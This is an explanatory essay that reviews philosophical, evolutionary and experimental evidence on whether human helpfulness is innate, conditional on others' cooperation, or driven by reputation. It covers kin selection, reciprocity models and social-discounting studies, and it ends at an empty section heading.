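# Is human helpfulness innate, conditional or driven by reputation? The evolutionary and cross-cultural evidence

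## What would make a helpful motive innate, conditional or reputational?

People give blood, donate to charities in countries they will never visit, and hand in strangers' lost property. Researchers call any act that benefits someone else prosocial behaviour, whatever the actor's motive. Psychologists, evolutionary biologists, economists and philosophers disagree about why people behave this way. Some scholars hold that concern for others is a basic human motive, which nearly everyone develops. Others think that most people help only if others do their share. Still others trace helpfulness to reputation, because helpers earn a good name, which brings them friends, partners and status.

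This debate is older than most of these disciplines. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*). Bernard Mandeville, in *The Fable of the Bees*, attributed virtue largely to pride and a taste for flattery. Joseph Butler and David Hume answered that people sometimes want another person's good for its own sake.

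One example illustrates most of the distinctions used in the modern debate. A woman finds a wallet on the street when nobody is in sight. It holds some cash and a card with the owner's phone number. She does not know the owner, but she calls the number. Why does she do it?

### Altruism in biology and in psychology

Biologists and philosophers use "altruism" to mean different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that, in biology, an organism behaves altruistically when its behaviour lowers its own reproductive fitness (roughly, the number of offspring it can expect) and raises the fitness of others, whatever its intentions. A sterile worker ant that spends its life tending the queen's brood is about as altruistic as an organism can be, though it presumably has no intentions. According to the entry, these effects on fitness are best measured over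 a whole lifetime. An animal that feeds a companion today and gets a meal back next week may have lost nothing overall, so much of what biologists call "reciprocal altruism" is not altruism by this definition.

Psychological altruism is wanting another's welfare for its own sake. The finder wants to ring the number because she wants the owner to have the wallet back, so her desire to ring is instrumental. If she wants the owner to have it back because she hopes for a reward, that desire is instrumental too. The chain has to end at a desire she does not hold as a means to anything else, which philosophers call an ultimate desire. Psychological altruism exists if some chains end at a desire for another person's well-being. Psychological egoism is the claim that they all end at self-interest.

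Asking the finder will not settle the matter, because she may not know her own motive. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, imagines that Pam saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist would say that Pam is after her own benefit, whether or not she is aware of it. Hobbes offered a gentler version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retells John Aubrey's story that Hobbes gave alms to a beggar and explained that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. The finder may likewise be bothered by the thought of the owner searching his pockets, and phoning him may relieve her discomfort.

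Some motives are also neither egoistic nor altruistic. Butler noticed that a person bent on revenge wants somebody else to suffer, which is neither self-interest nor concern for another's good. A finder who rings the owner because the money is not hers, and who would do the same for an owner too rich to notice the loss, may have an ultimate desire to do her duty. That motive would refute egoism without establishing altruism. An experiment that rules out one selfish motive therefore does not show that people care about each other's welfare.

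### Function and motive

The function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, while a motive is what a person aims at when acting. The two can be very different. A mother's love plausibly spread because the children of loving mothers were more likely to survive and pass on their mothers' genes. But a mother caring for a sick child wants the child to get better. She isn't thinking about genes and may never have heard of them. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* makes the general point that organisms are not "motivated to spread their genes", although it can look that way.

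Natural selection may even favour sincere concern for others. Following the philosopher Elliott Sober, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on biological altruism argues that if caring well for children is an evolutionary advantage, parents who really care will spread more of their genes than parents who only pretend to. Such a parent is a psychological altruist but usually not a biological one, since her care raises her own fitness, whereas a worker ant is a biological altruist but not a psychological one.

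Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, draw the same distinction between proximate "how" questions about the mental and social mechanisms behind moral behaviour and ultimate "why" questions about its consequences for fitness. (An ultimate explanation in biology is unrelated to an ultimate desire in philosophy.) Confusing the two questions leads to a familiar bad argument, which the biologist Michael Ghiselin summed up as "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". Even if honesty about other people's property benefited the finder's ancestors, she is a hypocrite only if she has a hidden aim of her own.

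Some philosophers doubt that a motive's origin is so irrelevant to its character. In a 2019 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz sort desires for other people's welfare by the process that produced them. Suppose the finder's parents praised her for sharing until she came to want other people's good with no thought of praise. On the standard account, she is an altruist. Piccinini and Schulz agree, but call her a "non-classical" altruist because learning from reward evolved to benefit the learner. They reserve "classical" for desires that arose by accident or from mechanisms that evolved despite a disadvantage to their bearer. Both sides accept that a learning process that evolved to benefit the learner can produce a desire for someone else's good, which seems more important than the choice of label.

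### What "innate" commits one to

A helpful motive is innate, in the sense relevant here, if it develops reliably across a wide range of upbringings without anyone specifically teaching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) discusses a similar definition by Sober, in which a trait is innate for a given genotype if it emerges in every environment within some range.

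The definition allows for learning. Some songbirds produce their species' song even when raised in silence. Others have to hear song first, but any song will do. Still others sing properly only after sessions of call and response with a tutor of their own species. The philosopher André Ariew ranks these songs from more to less innate according to how well development keeps to its course when the surroundings change, a property biologists call canalization. Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, also treat innateness as a matter of degree, but they measure it by how far a trait's causes lie within the organism at the time of its origin. The finder of the wallet had to learn about money, ownership and telephones, but if her motive is innate, the concern that led her to use this knowledge would have developed under almost any ordinary upbringing.

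An innate concern for others could still vary between people. It might be strong in one person, weak in another, and outweighed in a third by the need to get to work on time. Geneticists can estimate how much of the variation in a trait within a population is due to genetic differences, but that doesn't show whether the trait is innate. Having one head is innate, for example, but all humans have one, so there is no variation for genes to explain.

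Universality is weaker evidence of innateness than it seems, because people everywhere can learn the same thing. Stephen Stich's example is the belief that water quenches thirst, which everybody holds and has presumably learned. If people in every society returned lost wallets, it might be because every society has reason to teach them to. Griffiths and Machery also raise a problem for Ariew's ranking. A trait can stay the same under one kind of environmental change but not another, so there may be no single degree of innateness. A useful claim about helpfulness would therefore specify the change, such as growing up without praise for sharing or without generous adults to copy. "Innate" also does not mean "unalterable". In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap criticized a writer who posited a "pugnacious instinct" and inferred that war would always be necessary. Similarly, an instinct for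 kindness would not show that people will always be kind.

### Helping on condition

A conditional motive is one whose strength depends on what other people do. The simplest form is direct reciprocity, which means helping those who have helped you or will help you. It fits the finder badly because she and the owner are strangers. She may still be a conditional cooperator, someone who contributes more to a common good when others contribute more. Honesty about lost property is a common good of a sort, and if she is such a person, she rings because she believes that people in this town generally do. Some researchers propose a stronger disposition called strong reciprocity, which is a willingness to cooperate, and to punish cheats at a loss to oneself, even when no future benefit is possible. A strong reciprocator might ring the owner and also confront a neighbour who had pocketed someone else's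 wallet.

Conditional helping need not be selfish. Someone who returns lost property because strangers she will never meet do the same may gain nothing by it, and she may want fairness. Conditional helping need not be learned either, since a readiness to match others could develop in nearly every child.

### Three claims about reputation

A good reputation can benefit people in two ways. In indirect reciprocity, third parties help people who have a record of helping others. In partner choice, people compete to attract partners, and a reputation for generosity or fairness gives them an advantage. *No good deed goes unpunished* describes both as cases in which help that requires a sacrifice reveals something about the helper's character or intentions, and observers gain by paying attention and teaming up with cooperative people. Calling help "reputational" can therefore mean three different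 things.

The finder may think that the owner could post a grateful message online, or that a camera may have filmed her picking up the cash, and decide that keeping it is not worth the risk. This is the simplest kind of reputational motive, helping in order to look like a good person or a good partner.

A person may instead be disposed to respond to signs of an audience, with no thought of gain. Footsteps, a lit window or a painted pair of eyes would then make her more honest, and she may be unaware of the effect. The audience can also be imaginary, as when she helps so that she can think of herself as someone others would admire. Self-image is a closely related motive, and the University of Michigan's report on a lost-wallet experiment in 40 countries mentions people's aversion to seeing themselves as thieves.

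Someone who returns a lost wallet may simply care about its owner, and this kind of care may have spread because people who had it earned a good name. *Moral Reputation* (2012) proposes that the function of moral behaviour may be to secure a reputation as a cooperator, and that the best way to get one may be to act on genuine moral motives. This is plausible because someone who is honest only before witnesses will sooner or later misjudge whether there are any, and being caught once can lose her more than she would gain by keeping several wallets. The paper also suggests that a separate concern for reputation evolved, because a good name may be too important to leave to the moral sense alone. The same person could therefore return the wallet both because she cares about the owner and because she wants a good name.

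If her care has this origin, it can be both innate and reputational. "Innate" describes how the motive develops in her, and "reputational" describes why it spread. She herself wants the owner to have his wallet back. *Is human morality innate?* makes a similar argument about reciprocity: if morality is innate, reciprocal altruism could explain how it evolved. Two claims contradict each other only if they give incompatible answers to the same question, such as that her ultimate desire is the owner's relief and that it is solely her own standing.

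### What would separate the hypotheses

A single honest phone call from an empty street is consistent with nearly all of these accounts. It is more informative to see how people's behavior changes with the circumstances. The predictions below follow from the definitions, assuming each motive works alone, which it seldom does in real people.

| Account of the finder | In the empty street | A change that should matter | A change that should not |
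|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the owner's welfare for its own sake | She returns the wallet | She learns that the owner does not need it | She becomes certain that nobody will ever know |
| She wants to end her own distress | She returns it if nothing easier works | A distraction takes her mind off the owner | She becomes certain that nobody will ever know |
| She cooperates if others do | She returns it if she thinks others would | She hears that most people here keep what they find | She becomes certain that nobody will ever know |
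| She calculates the effect on her name | She keeps it if she feels safe | She learns of a hidden camera | She notices a poster of staring eyes |
| She responds to signs of watching | She is less likely to return it | She notices a poster of staring eyes | She gets proof that the street is empty, with the poster still in view |
| She cares sincerely, and such care spread because it earned a good name | She returns it | She learns that the owner does not need it | She becomes certain that nobody will ever know |

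The top and bottom rows are identical, and no change to the street scene can distinguish them, because one is a claim about motive and the other adds a claim about function. To test the claim about function, it would help to know whether people choose sincere helpers as partners, and whether sincere helpers favour the kinds of help that observers admire over the kinds that do the most good.

Concern for the owner and a wish for credit are easier to tell apart. If another passer-by has already arranged the wallet's return, a finder who wants the owner to have it will be content, but one who wants the credit will be disappointed. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich and colleagues consider some desires hard to classify, such as the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering.

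### The three standard games

Experimenters often replace the wallet with a game for real money, in which they can change one circumstance at a time.

In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money with a stranger, who can neither refuse nor retaliate, so a player who cares only about money keeps everything. Of the three games, it is the closest to the wallet, but the player knows it is an experiment and may suspect that somebody will see the result. A gift shows that the player preferred to give, but not why. In a review, Clavien and Chapuisat use the term "preference altruism" for a costly act that comes from a preference for improving others' welfare, even if that preference is only a means to the giver's own pleasure. Economists who report "altruism" in a game may mean only this.

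In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A generous offer may come from fear of rejection, so researchers compare it with what people give in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. Rejections also show that some people will give up money to deny it to someone who made a stingy offer.

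In the public goods game, several players decide how much to put into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it out equally. Suppose four players hold 20 coins each and the multiplier is 1.6. Each coin contributed becomes 1.6 coins for the group but returns only 0.4 of a coin to the contributor, so a player always earns more by keeping it, whatever the others do. Each player ends with 32 coins if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 44 coins and the others with 24 each. An experimenter who tells players what the others have contributed before they choose can see who gives regardless, who never gives, and who gives more when others have given more.

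## How can natural selection favour helping others?

In the public goods game, a player earns more by keeping her coins, whatever the others do. Helpful animals face much the same problem in evolution. Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) compares cooperators, who help, with defectors, who accept help but never give it. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, both types receive about the same amount of help, but only cooperators lose fitness by giving it. Defectors therefore leave more offspring and eventually take over, even though a population of only cooperators would have the highest average fitness.

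Helping can spread only if enough of its benefits return to the helper or go to others who carry the same tendency to help. Biologists have proposed several ways this could happen. To compare them, this section assumes that the recipient gains three times what the helper loses (b = 3, c = 1).

### Kin selection

A gene that makes its bearer help a sibling can spread because the sibling may carry the same gene. In the 1960s, W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours such help if rb > c, where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is their relatedness, the probability that they share a given gene by descent. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. If help costs the helper 1 unit and gives the recipient 3, selection favours helping a sibling, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than the cost. It opposes helping a cousin, because 0.125 ×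 3 = 0.375 is less than the cost. The cousin would have to gain more than eight times what the helper loses. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had already joked, as Nowak recalls, "I will jump into the river to save two brothers or eight cousins", the numbers at which the genetic gains and losses balance.

*Evolution of Cooperation* defines an individual's "inclusive fitness" as its own reproductive success plus its effects on the reproductive success of its relatives. A sterile worker ant can still have high inclusive fitness because it shares genes with the queen, who passes them on.

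Kin selection could only work through feelings and through cues that usually indicate kinship, such as having grown up in the same household, because people don't calculate relatedness before pulling a brother out of a river. We would expect it to produce a strong concern for particular people that doesn't depend on getting help in return. Since the cues are imperfect, this concern could also extend to an adopted sister or a childhood friend. However, kin selection doesn't explain why people would help someone who shows no sign of being a relative.

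### Direct reciprocity

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that selection can favour helping a non-relative who later returns the favour. If w is the chance, after each encounter, that the same two individuals will meet again, they meet 1/(1 − w) times on average. If they help each other every time, each gains an average total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A cheat who accepts help without returning it gains b only once, because the partner then stops helping. Reciprocating is better if (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again must exceed one third. If it is one half, the pair meets twice on average, so reciprocators gain 4 each and a cheat gains 3.

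This condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A population of defectors can also be stable, because a lone reciprocator would have no one to cooperate with.

The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the partner did last. It won two computer tournaments organized by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, but one mistaken refusal sets off a long series of retaliations. Nowak describes a more generous version that forgives a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, or two times in three with these numbers. Selection for direct reciprocity might therefore produce some readiness to forgive, along with trust, gratitude and anger at cheats. Trivers explained several of these emotions this way. They make help conditional on the partner's behaviour, but a grateful person can help without calculating what she will get next.

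### Indirect reciprocity

Many people who receive help will never be able to return it. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. If people help everyone except known defectors, and q is the chance of knowing someone's record, a defector still receives help with probability 1 − q. Per round of giving and receiving, a cooperator gains b − c and a defector gains b(1 − q), so cooperators do better if q > c/b. In the example, people must know more than a third of each other's records.

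The rule does not specify what counts as a good record. In Nowak and Karl Sigmund's model, each person has an "image score" that rises by one point after every act of help and falls by one after every refusal. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which Milinski and Claus Wedekind tested whether people use such information. Swiss students played under pseudonyms in eight groups of ten. They could pay 2 francs to give another player 4, knowing that this player could never repay them directly. In seven of the eight groups, the players who received money had better records on average than those who got nothing.

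Under image scoring, a person who refuses to help a miser damages her own score, even if everyone agrees that the miser deserved it. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a "standing" rule instead, under which a refusal counts against someone only if the recipient was in good standing. In theoretical comparisons, standing rules usually support cooperation better, but people do not seem to follow them. In another experiment, Milinski and his co-workers planted a player who always refused to give. The other players penalized those who turned this player down almost as often as image scoring would predict, and much more often than the standing rule would. Those who had turned the miser down also gave more to others, which makes sense if they expected their refusal to hurt their reputation.

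Milinski's explanation is that standing requires too much information. To decide whether a refusal was justified, an observer has to know the record of the person refused, which may itself depend on earlier refusals. A running total of good and bad deeds is still useful even if a few are missing.

Either rule gives people a reason to care what others think of them, but the motive we would expect depends on the rule. If observers mostly count refusals, people should want to be seen helping almost anyone. If observers judge the reasons for a refusal, people also need a sense of who deserves help.

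### Partner choice and costly signals

In these models of reciprocity, individuals don't choose whom they meet, but real people can look for better partners and leave bad ones. Gilbert Roberts and Pat Barclay have argued that people therefore compete to be more generous than their rivals, which Roberts called "competitive altruism". In the simplest version, generosity benefits the giver if what they give up is less than the value of a good partnership multiplied by the increase in their chance of being chosen. If a partnership is worth 10 units and a generous act uses up 1, the giver gains on average when the act raises that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

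Baumard, André and Sperber argue that partner choice favours fairness more than unlimited generosity. Someone who takes too large a share of joint gains loses partners to fairer rivals, but someone who gives too much away would do better with another partner. If everyone has equally good alternative partners, selection should favour dividing the gains so that neither side has reason to leave. A desire to treat others fairly would motivate people to divide gains this way.

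Generosity can also work as a costly signal. In *The role of culture in evolutionary theories of human cooperation*, Qirko summarizes this as apparently wasteful spending that advertises qualities which attract greater rewards. A signal is reliable if people who lack the quality cannot produce it or would not gain enough from it. Suppose that a gift costing 4 persuades someone to become a partner. A person who intends to cooperate for ten rounds gains 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 from the partnership, far more than the gift costs, while a cheat who plans to take 3 once and leave would lose 1 overall.

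These two kinds of signal may produce different motives. Someone who advertises wealth or skill benefits from visible, expensive gifts, whether or not the gifts help the recipient much. *Moral Reputation* suggests that sincere care may be the best way to show that one will be a reliable partner.

### Competition between groups

Selection can also act on groups. In a simple model that Nowak describes, cooperators help members of their own group, and groups that grow large enough split in two and replace others. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. Cooperation spreads if this advantage between groups is greater than the defectors' advantage within them. The usual objection is that migration quickly makes groups genetically similar, so selection has little difference between them to act on.

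Cultural learning could keep groups different. Joseph Henrich, among others, argues that people tend to adopt the customs of the group they live in. If newcomers do the same, migration does much less to erase the differences between groups. Groups with more cooperative customs can then grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, a process called cultural group selection. Over many generations, genes that make people good at learning and following local norms could also spread. Proponents call the resulting disposition a "norm psychology". A person who has it may come to want to do what her community considers right, even when she would gain by breaking the rule.

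Ernst Fehr, Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis have used similar ideas to explain strong reciprocity. Strong reciprocators are at a disadvantage within their own group because they bear the burden of punishing cheats while others benefit. But Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson pointed out in 2003 that this disadvantage shrinks as cheats become rare, because punishers have hardly anyone to punish. Fairly weak competition between groups might then be enough to maintain strong reciprocity.

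*Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports an experiment in which competition between groups greatly increased cooperation within them. This happened in a public goods game, even when the experimenters formed new groups every round. However, the competition also brought each player's financial interest closer to the group's, so even selfish players had more reason to cooperate. The result shows how competition can encourage cooperation today, but provides little evidence about whether it shaped human motives in the past.

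### The dispute about one-off encounters

*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who leaves a tip in a restaurant she will never return to. The waiter isn't related to her and cannot repay her, and nobody she knows is watching. Generosity in anonymous dictator games is puzzling for the same reasons.

Proponents of strong reciprocity explain this behaviour by arguing that people evolved to cooperate even without a prospect of return, because groups of such people did better. Qirko notes that many other researchers think kin selection, reciprocity and signalling can explain all human cooperation, if necessary as evolved tendencies misfiring in new environments. Ancestral humans lived in small groups and rarely met anyone only once, so they may have evolved to treat everybody as a possible long-term partner. The difficulty with this explanation is that the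 traveller knows she won't be back, yet doesn't act on that knowledge.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, answered that such knowledge is never certain, and that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. Suppose repeated relationships last ten rounds on average and the partner is willing to reciprocate. Cooperating throughout earns 20, while defecting earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Mistaking a relationship for a one-off encounter therefore loses 17, while the opposite mistake loses only 1. Even if the chance of a repeated relationship is just 16%, defecting loses 0.16 × 17 = 2.72 on average, compared with 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 for cooperating.

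Their simulations tested whether selection would favour this bet. In each generation, 500 agents formed pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each can give up c so that the other gains b. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly. Each agent received an imperfect cue about which kind of pair it was in, calculated the odds correctly, and cooperated with an inherited probability. Agents in the first generation almost never cooperated if they believed an encounter was one-off.

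After 10,000 generations, agents in Delton and colleagues' model usually cooperated even when they believed an encounter was one-off. With b = 3 and c = 1, and with cues that made this belief wrong 16% of the time, they cooperated 87% of the time if repeated relationships averaged five rounds and 96% if they averaged ten. With better cues, which made the belief wrong only 7% of the time, they still cooperated 47% of the time in the ten-round case. The model left out third parties, but Delton and colleagues expect that a risk to reputation would make defection even less attractive.

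The result depends on what happens after a refusal. Agents in this model could only play tit-for-tat or always defect, so one mistaken refusal ended the relationship. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, reran the simulations with agents that could make amends. One new strategy defects in the first round and cooperates in any later rounds. Against tit-for-tat, it gains 3 in the first round and loses 1 in the second, when its partner retaliates, and then both cooperate. Two cooperators would have gained 4 each over the same two rounds, so a mistaken refusal now loses about 2 rather than 17. When the chance of a repeated relationship is 16%, defecting first now has the higher expected payoff.

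This repentant strategy reduced cooperation in one-off encounters. Zefferman then added a forgiving strategy, which retaliates only after two refusals in a row, and a choosier repentant one, which cooperates from the second round but stops for good if its partner defects after that. One-off cooperation then almost disappeared. He also analysed the case in which agents have no cue, using 250 combinations of benefits, relationship lengths and frequencies of one-off encounters. Starting with cooperation was stable in about 85% of the combinations against permanent defectors and in 64% against the simple repentant strategy. It was never stable when the population included the forgiving and choosier repentant strategies.

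Zefferman concludes that repeated encounters can lead to many customs, including some in which everyone begins by defecting. An individual would then do best to learn the local custom, as in the norm psychology hypothesis, and competition between groups would favour the more cooperative customs.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation*, replied that their model predicts these results. Where one-off cooperation disappeared in Zefferman's simulations, defecting first was best even for an agent certain that the relationship would be long, so the agent lost nothing by mistaking a relationship for a one-off encounter. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked only what uncertainty would add to it. This seems a fair defence of the model's logic, but it limits what the model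 explains. One-off generosity follows if cooperating first is already the best way to begin a long relationship, and Zefferman argued that it may not be.

Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) make a different criticism in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*. They show that the evolved behaviour is what an unbiased, rational agent would choose, so it doesn't require a built-in tendency to misjudge one-off encounters. The sums above illustrate this, since an agent who knows that the chance of meeting again is only 16% still does better by cooperating. Zimmermann and Efferson also object that the agents can only reciprocate by tit-for-tat and cannot adjust when they learn more about how long a relationship will last.

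### Combining repeated encounters with group competition

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) argue in *Super-additive cooperation* that neither repeated encounters nor group competition reliably explains cooperation by itself. Players in their model can give any part of an endowment to a partner, who receives double the amount and can then give something back on the same terms. A strategy consists of an opening gift and a rule for responding to the partner's latest gift. "Escalating" players respond with more than they received, where possible, and "de-escalating" players with less. "Ambiguous" players, which earlier models generally ignored, respond to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones.

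When players met repeatedly but groups did not compete, escalating strategies often spread at first. Once everybody was giving nearly everything, how steeply each player would escalate made little difference, so this trait drifted at random. Eventually it reached a point where ambiguous players could invade. De-escalating players then replaced the ambiguous players, and cooperation collapsed. Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 hardly helped. Cooperation lasted only if the researchers excluded ambiguous strategies from the start, and they see no biological justification for doing so.

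Without repeated encounters, group competition produced cooperation only when three strict conditions held together. Migration had to be fairly low (8 of 24 group members per generation rather than 16), the outcome of contests had to depend very strongly on which group had more resources, and the gains from cooperation had to stay in the group until the contest instead of leaving with migrants. When repeated encounters and group competition were combined, cooperation evolved under a much wider range of conditions, including high migration. Repeated encounters allowed cooperation to escalate, and group competition kept it from collapsing, even though differences between groups accounted for only about 4–7% of the total variation in strategies.

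The combined model predicts generous opening gifts and escalation within the group, but small opening gifts and de-escalation towards outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found this pattern when Ngenika and Perepka people in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea played a one-off version of the game. The match is striking because neither mechanism alone reliably predicted this pattern. But the data come from two groups in one region, and people who had learned to favour their own group might play the same way. Researchers also don't know how often ancestral people moved between groups, or which groups fought each other, so it is hard to say which simulated conditions were realistic.

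### Why the models leave the motive open

A woman may help the people she lives among because she feels warmly towards them, without thinking about what she will get back. For much of human evolution, those people would have included relatives and partners she would meet again. They would have gossiped about her and chosen their companions partly by reputation, and her survival would have depended on how well the group did. All of the routes could therefore have favoured her warmth, and we could not tell from the warmth itself which of them did.

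Selection for reciprocity can also produce different motives. In Delton and colleagues' first set of simulations, agents cooperated despite believing that they would get nothing back. In a second set, agents cooperated if, and only if, they believed that a relationship would continue, because they expected a return. The amount of evidence they needed for that belief could evolve, and they became so reluctant to conclude that an encounter was one-off that they cooperated in about 60% of encounters that really were. People like the first agents might be sincerely generous, while people like the second would be self-interested but too optimistic. Delton and colleagues suggest that human generosity may operate without any apparent prospect of gain, but their simulations produced both kinds of agent.

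The routes differ more clearly in whom they would lead the woman to help. Kin selection would make her favour a sister over a cousin even if both were equally likely to help her in return, which direct reciprocity alone would not. Competition between groups would make her more willing to help a stranger from her own group than a stranger from another.

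## How strongly do people favour relatives, friends and their own group?

Plenty of everyday evidence shows that people favour closer relatives, as kin selection predicts. Madsen, Tunney and colleagues (2007) point out in *Kinship and altruism* that people in industrial societies divide their estates among relatives roughly in proportion to relatedness. Subsistence farmers are about twice as likely to cooperate with relatives as with non-relatives. But relatives also tend to live nearby, know each other well and owe each other favours, so these observations can't show that kinship itself makes the difference.

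### Enduring pain for relatives

Madsen and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which helping was painful. Participants sat against a wall as if on a chair, with their thighs and calves at right angles, for as long as they could bear it. The pain increases sharply after about 100 seconds. The longer participants held the position, the more money the experimenters paid to a recipient named beforehand. In different trials, the money went to the participant, a parent or sibling, a relative such as an aunt or grandparent, or a cousin.

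In the first experiment, 24 Oxford students earned 40p for themselves or a relative for every 20 seconds they held out. On average they held out longest for themselves, then for parents and siblings, and less long for more distant relatives. They did not reliably distinguish between cousins and the group containing aunts and grandparents, although cousins are only half as closely related, and the men held out longer for cousins. The second experiment used 40 London students, a higher rate of pay, and two unrelated recipients, a best friend and a children's charity. Students again held out longer for closer relatives, and this time they held out about as long for a parent or sibling as for themselves.

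Madsen and colleagues also tested Zulu participants in South Africa, using a tripwire and stopwatch because the sites had no electricity for the electronic timer. Zulu has different words for a mother's sister and a father's sister, so if favouring kin depended on how a language classifies relatives, the results might have differed there. They report that people in both cultures accepted more pain to benefit closer kin, though not in exact proportion to relatedness.

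These experiments required real effort, a clear advantage over asking people what they would do. They don't test Hamilton's rule precisely, because nobody can convert thigh pain and small sums of money into numbers of offspring. The British recipients also got a note explaining where the money came from, so participants could expect some gratitude. Madsen and colleagues tried to rule out reciprocity by including a best friend and, in one experiment, by asking participants whether they had received help from each recipient or expected any.

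It is also unclear how much of the preference for relatives is due to affection. *Going That Extra Mile* (Pollet, Roberts and Dunbar, 2013) found that people travel further to see closer relatives. Emotional closeness accounted for the difference among distant relatives, but people made longer journeys to see parents, children and siblings than their feelings of closeness would predict. *Reciprocal altruism, rather than kin selection, maintains nepotistic food transfers* (Allen-Arave, Gurven and Hill, 2008) studied food sharing among the Ache on a reservation and attributed gifts between relatives mainly to reciprocity. Relatives who live close by and trust each other make good exchange partners, so some favouritism towards kin would exist even if nobody cared about kinship itself.

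### How people recognise a sibling

*The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposes that people recognise siblings by two cues. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, who in ancestral conditions was almost certainly her sibling. A younger child never saw her older siblings as babies, so she relies on a weaker cue, how many years they lived together while growing up.

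To test this, the researchers asked 154 people aged 16 to 21 about their 287 siblings. Participants reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. When participants had no chance to see their mother with the sibling as a newborn, altruism increased with the years the two had lived together (a correlation of 0.41). When they did have that chance, altruism was high however long they had lived together (a correlation of 0.05). Without this stronger cue, participants needed to live with a sibling for about 14 to 18 years to become equally altruistic.

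Growing fond of the people one lives with could explain the effect of living together, but not why that effect disappears among people who saw their mother with the baby. Another possibility is that children who spend longer together may come from more stable or traditional families. Lieberman and colleagues answer this with data on incest. Disgust at the thought of sexual contact with a sibling followed the same pattern as altruism. Among people who had not seen their mother with the baby, those who had lived longer with an opposite-sex sibling also condemned incest between other people's siblings more strongly. Years with a same-sex sibling had no such effect, although they should reflect family stability just as well.

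The study also bears on whether favouritism towards kin is innate. Lieberman and colleagues argue that a child could not learn from experience which cues indicate kinship, because she would already need to know who her relatives were. Living together predicted altruism better than participants' beliefs about whether a sibling was genetically related, and it did so even for siblings they knew to be adopted or step-siblings. This counts against the objection that children favour relatives because adults tell them who their relatives are.

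The evidence is correlational, since researchers can't assign children to families, and the researchers used family histories to infer who had seen the stronger cue. People also have more opportunities to do favours for some siblings than for others. Willingness to donate a kidney doesn't depend on such opportunities and showed the same pattern, but people may say yes on a questionnaire and not go through with a donation.

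### Measuring social distance

Most of the people we deal with are not relatives, yet we care about some of them far more than others. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured this by asking how much money people would give up so that someone else could have $75. In the usual procedure, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, then make a series of choices between money for themselves and $75 for, say, the tenth person on the list. If a participant chooses $75 for herself over $75 for the tenth person, but lets that person have the $75 when she could only get $65, researchers estimate that she would give up about $70.

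The amount falls with social distance approximately according to this formula:

v = V/(1 + kN)

Here v is the amount a person would give up, N is the recipient's place on her list, V is the value before any discount for distance, and k is the steepness of the discount. If V is $75 and k is 0.05, she would give up about $71 (75/1.05) for the closest person on the list, $37.50 (75/2) for the 20th and $12.50 (75/6) for the 100th. The amount falls by about $34 between the closest person and the 20th, but by only another $25 over the next 80 places.

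The amount drops to half of V when N equals 1/k. In China, *What Makes You Generous?* estimated k at 0.044 for people raised in the countryside and 0.074 for people raised in cities. The rural group's generosity would therefore halve by about the 23rd person on the list, and the urban group's by about the 13th or 14th.

Two people can have the same k but different V, so that one gives twice as much to everybody. Some people even value a loved one's gain above their own. *Social discounting of pain* describes people who would rather let the closest person on their list have $75 than take $80 themselves. This is odd, because they could take the $80 and hand it over. Perhaps they wanted to show how close they were, or didn't trust themselves to pass the money on. But the paper found a similar preference when the choices involved pain, which nobody can hand over afterwards.

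Most participants in this research know the money is imaginary. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* notes that comparisons between real and imaginary payments have given different results. The dollar amounts are therefore less trustworthy than the general finding that people give up less for those they are less close to.

### Bangladesh and Indonesia

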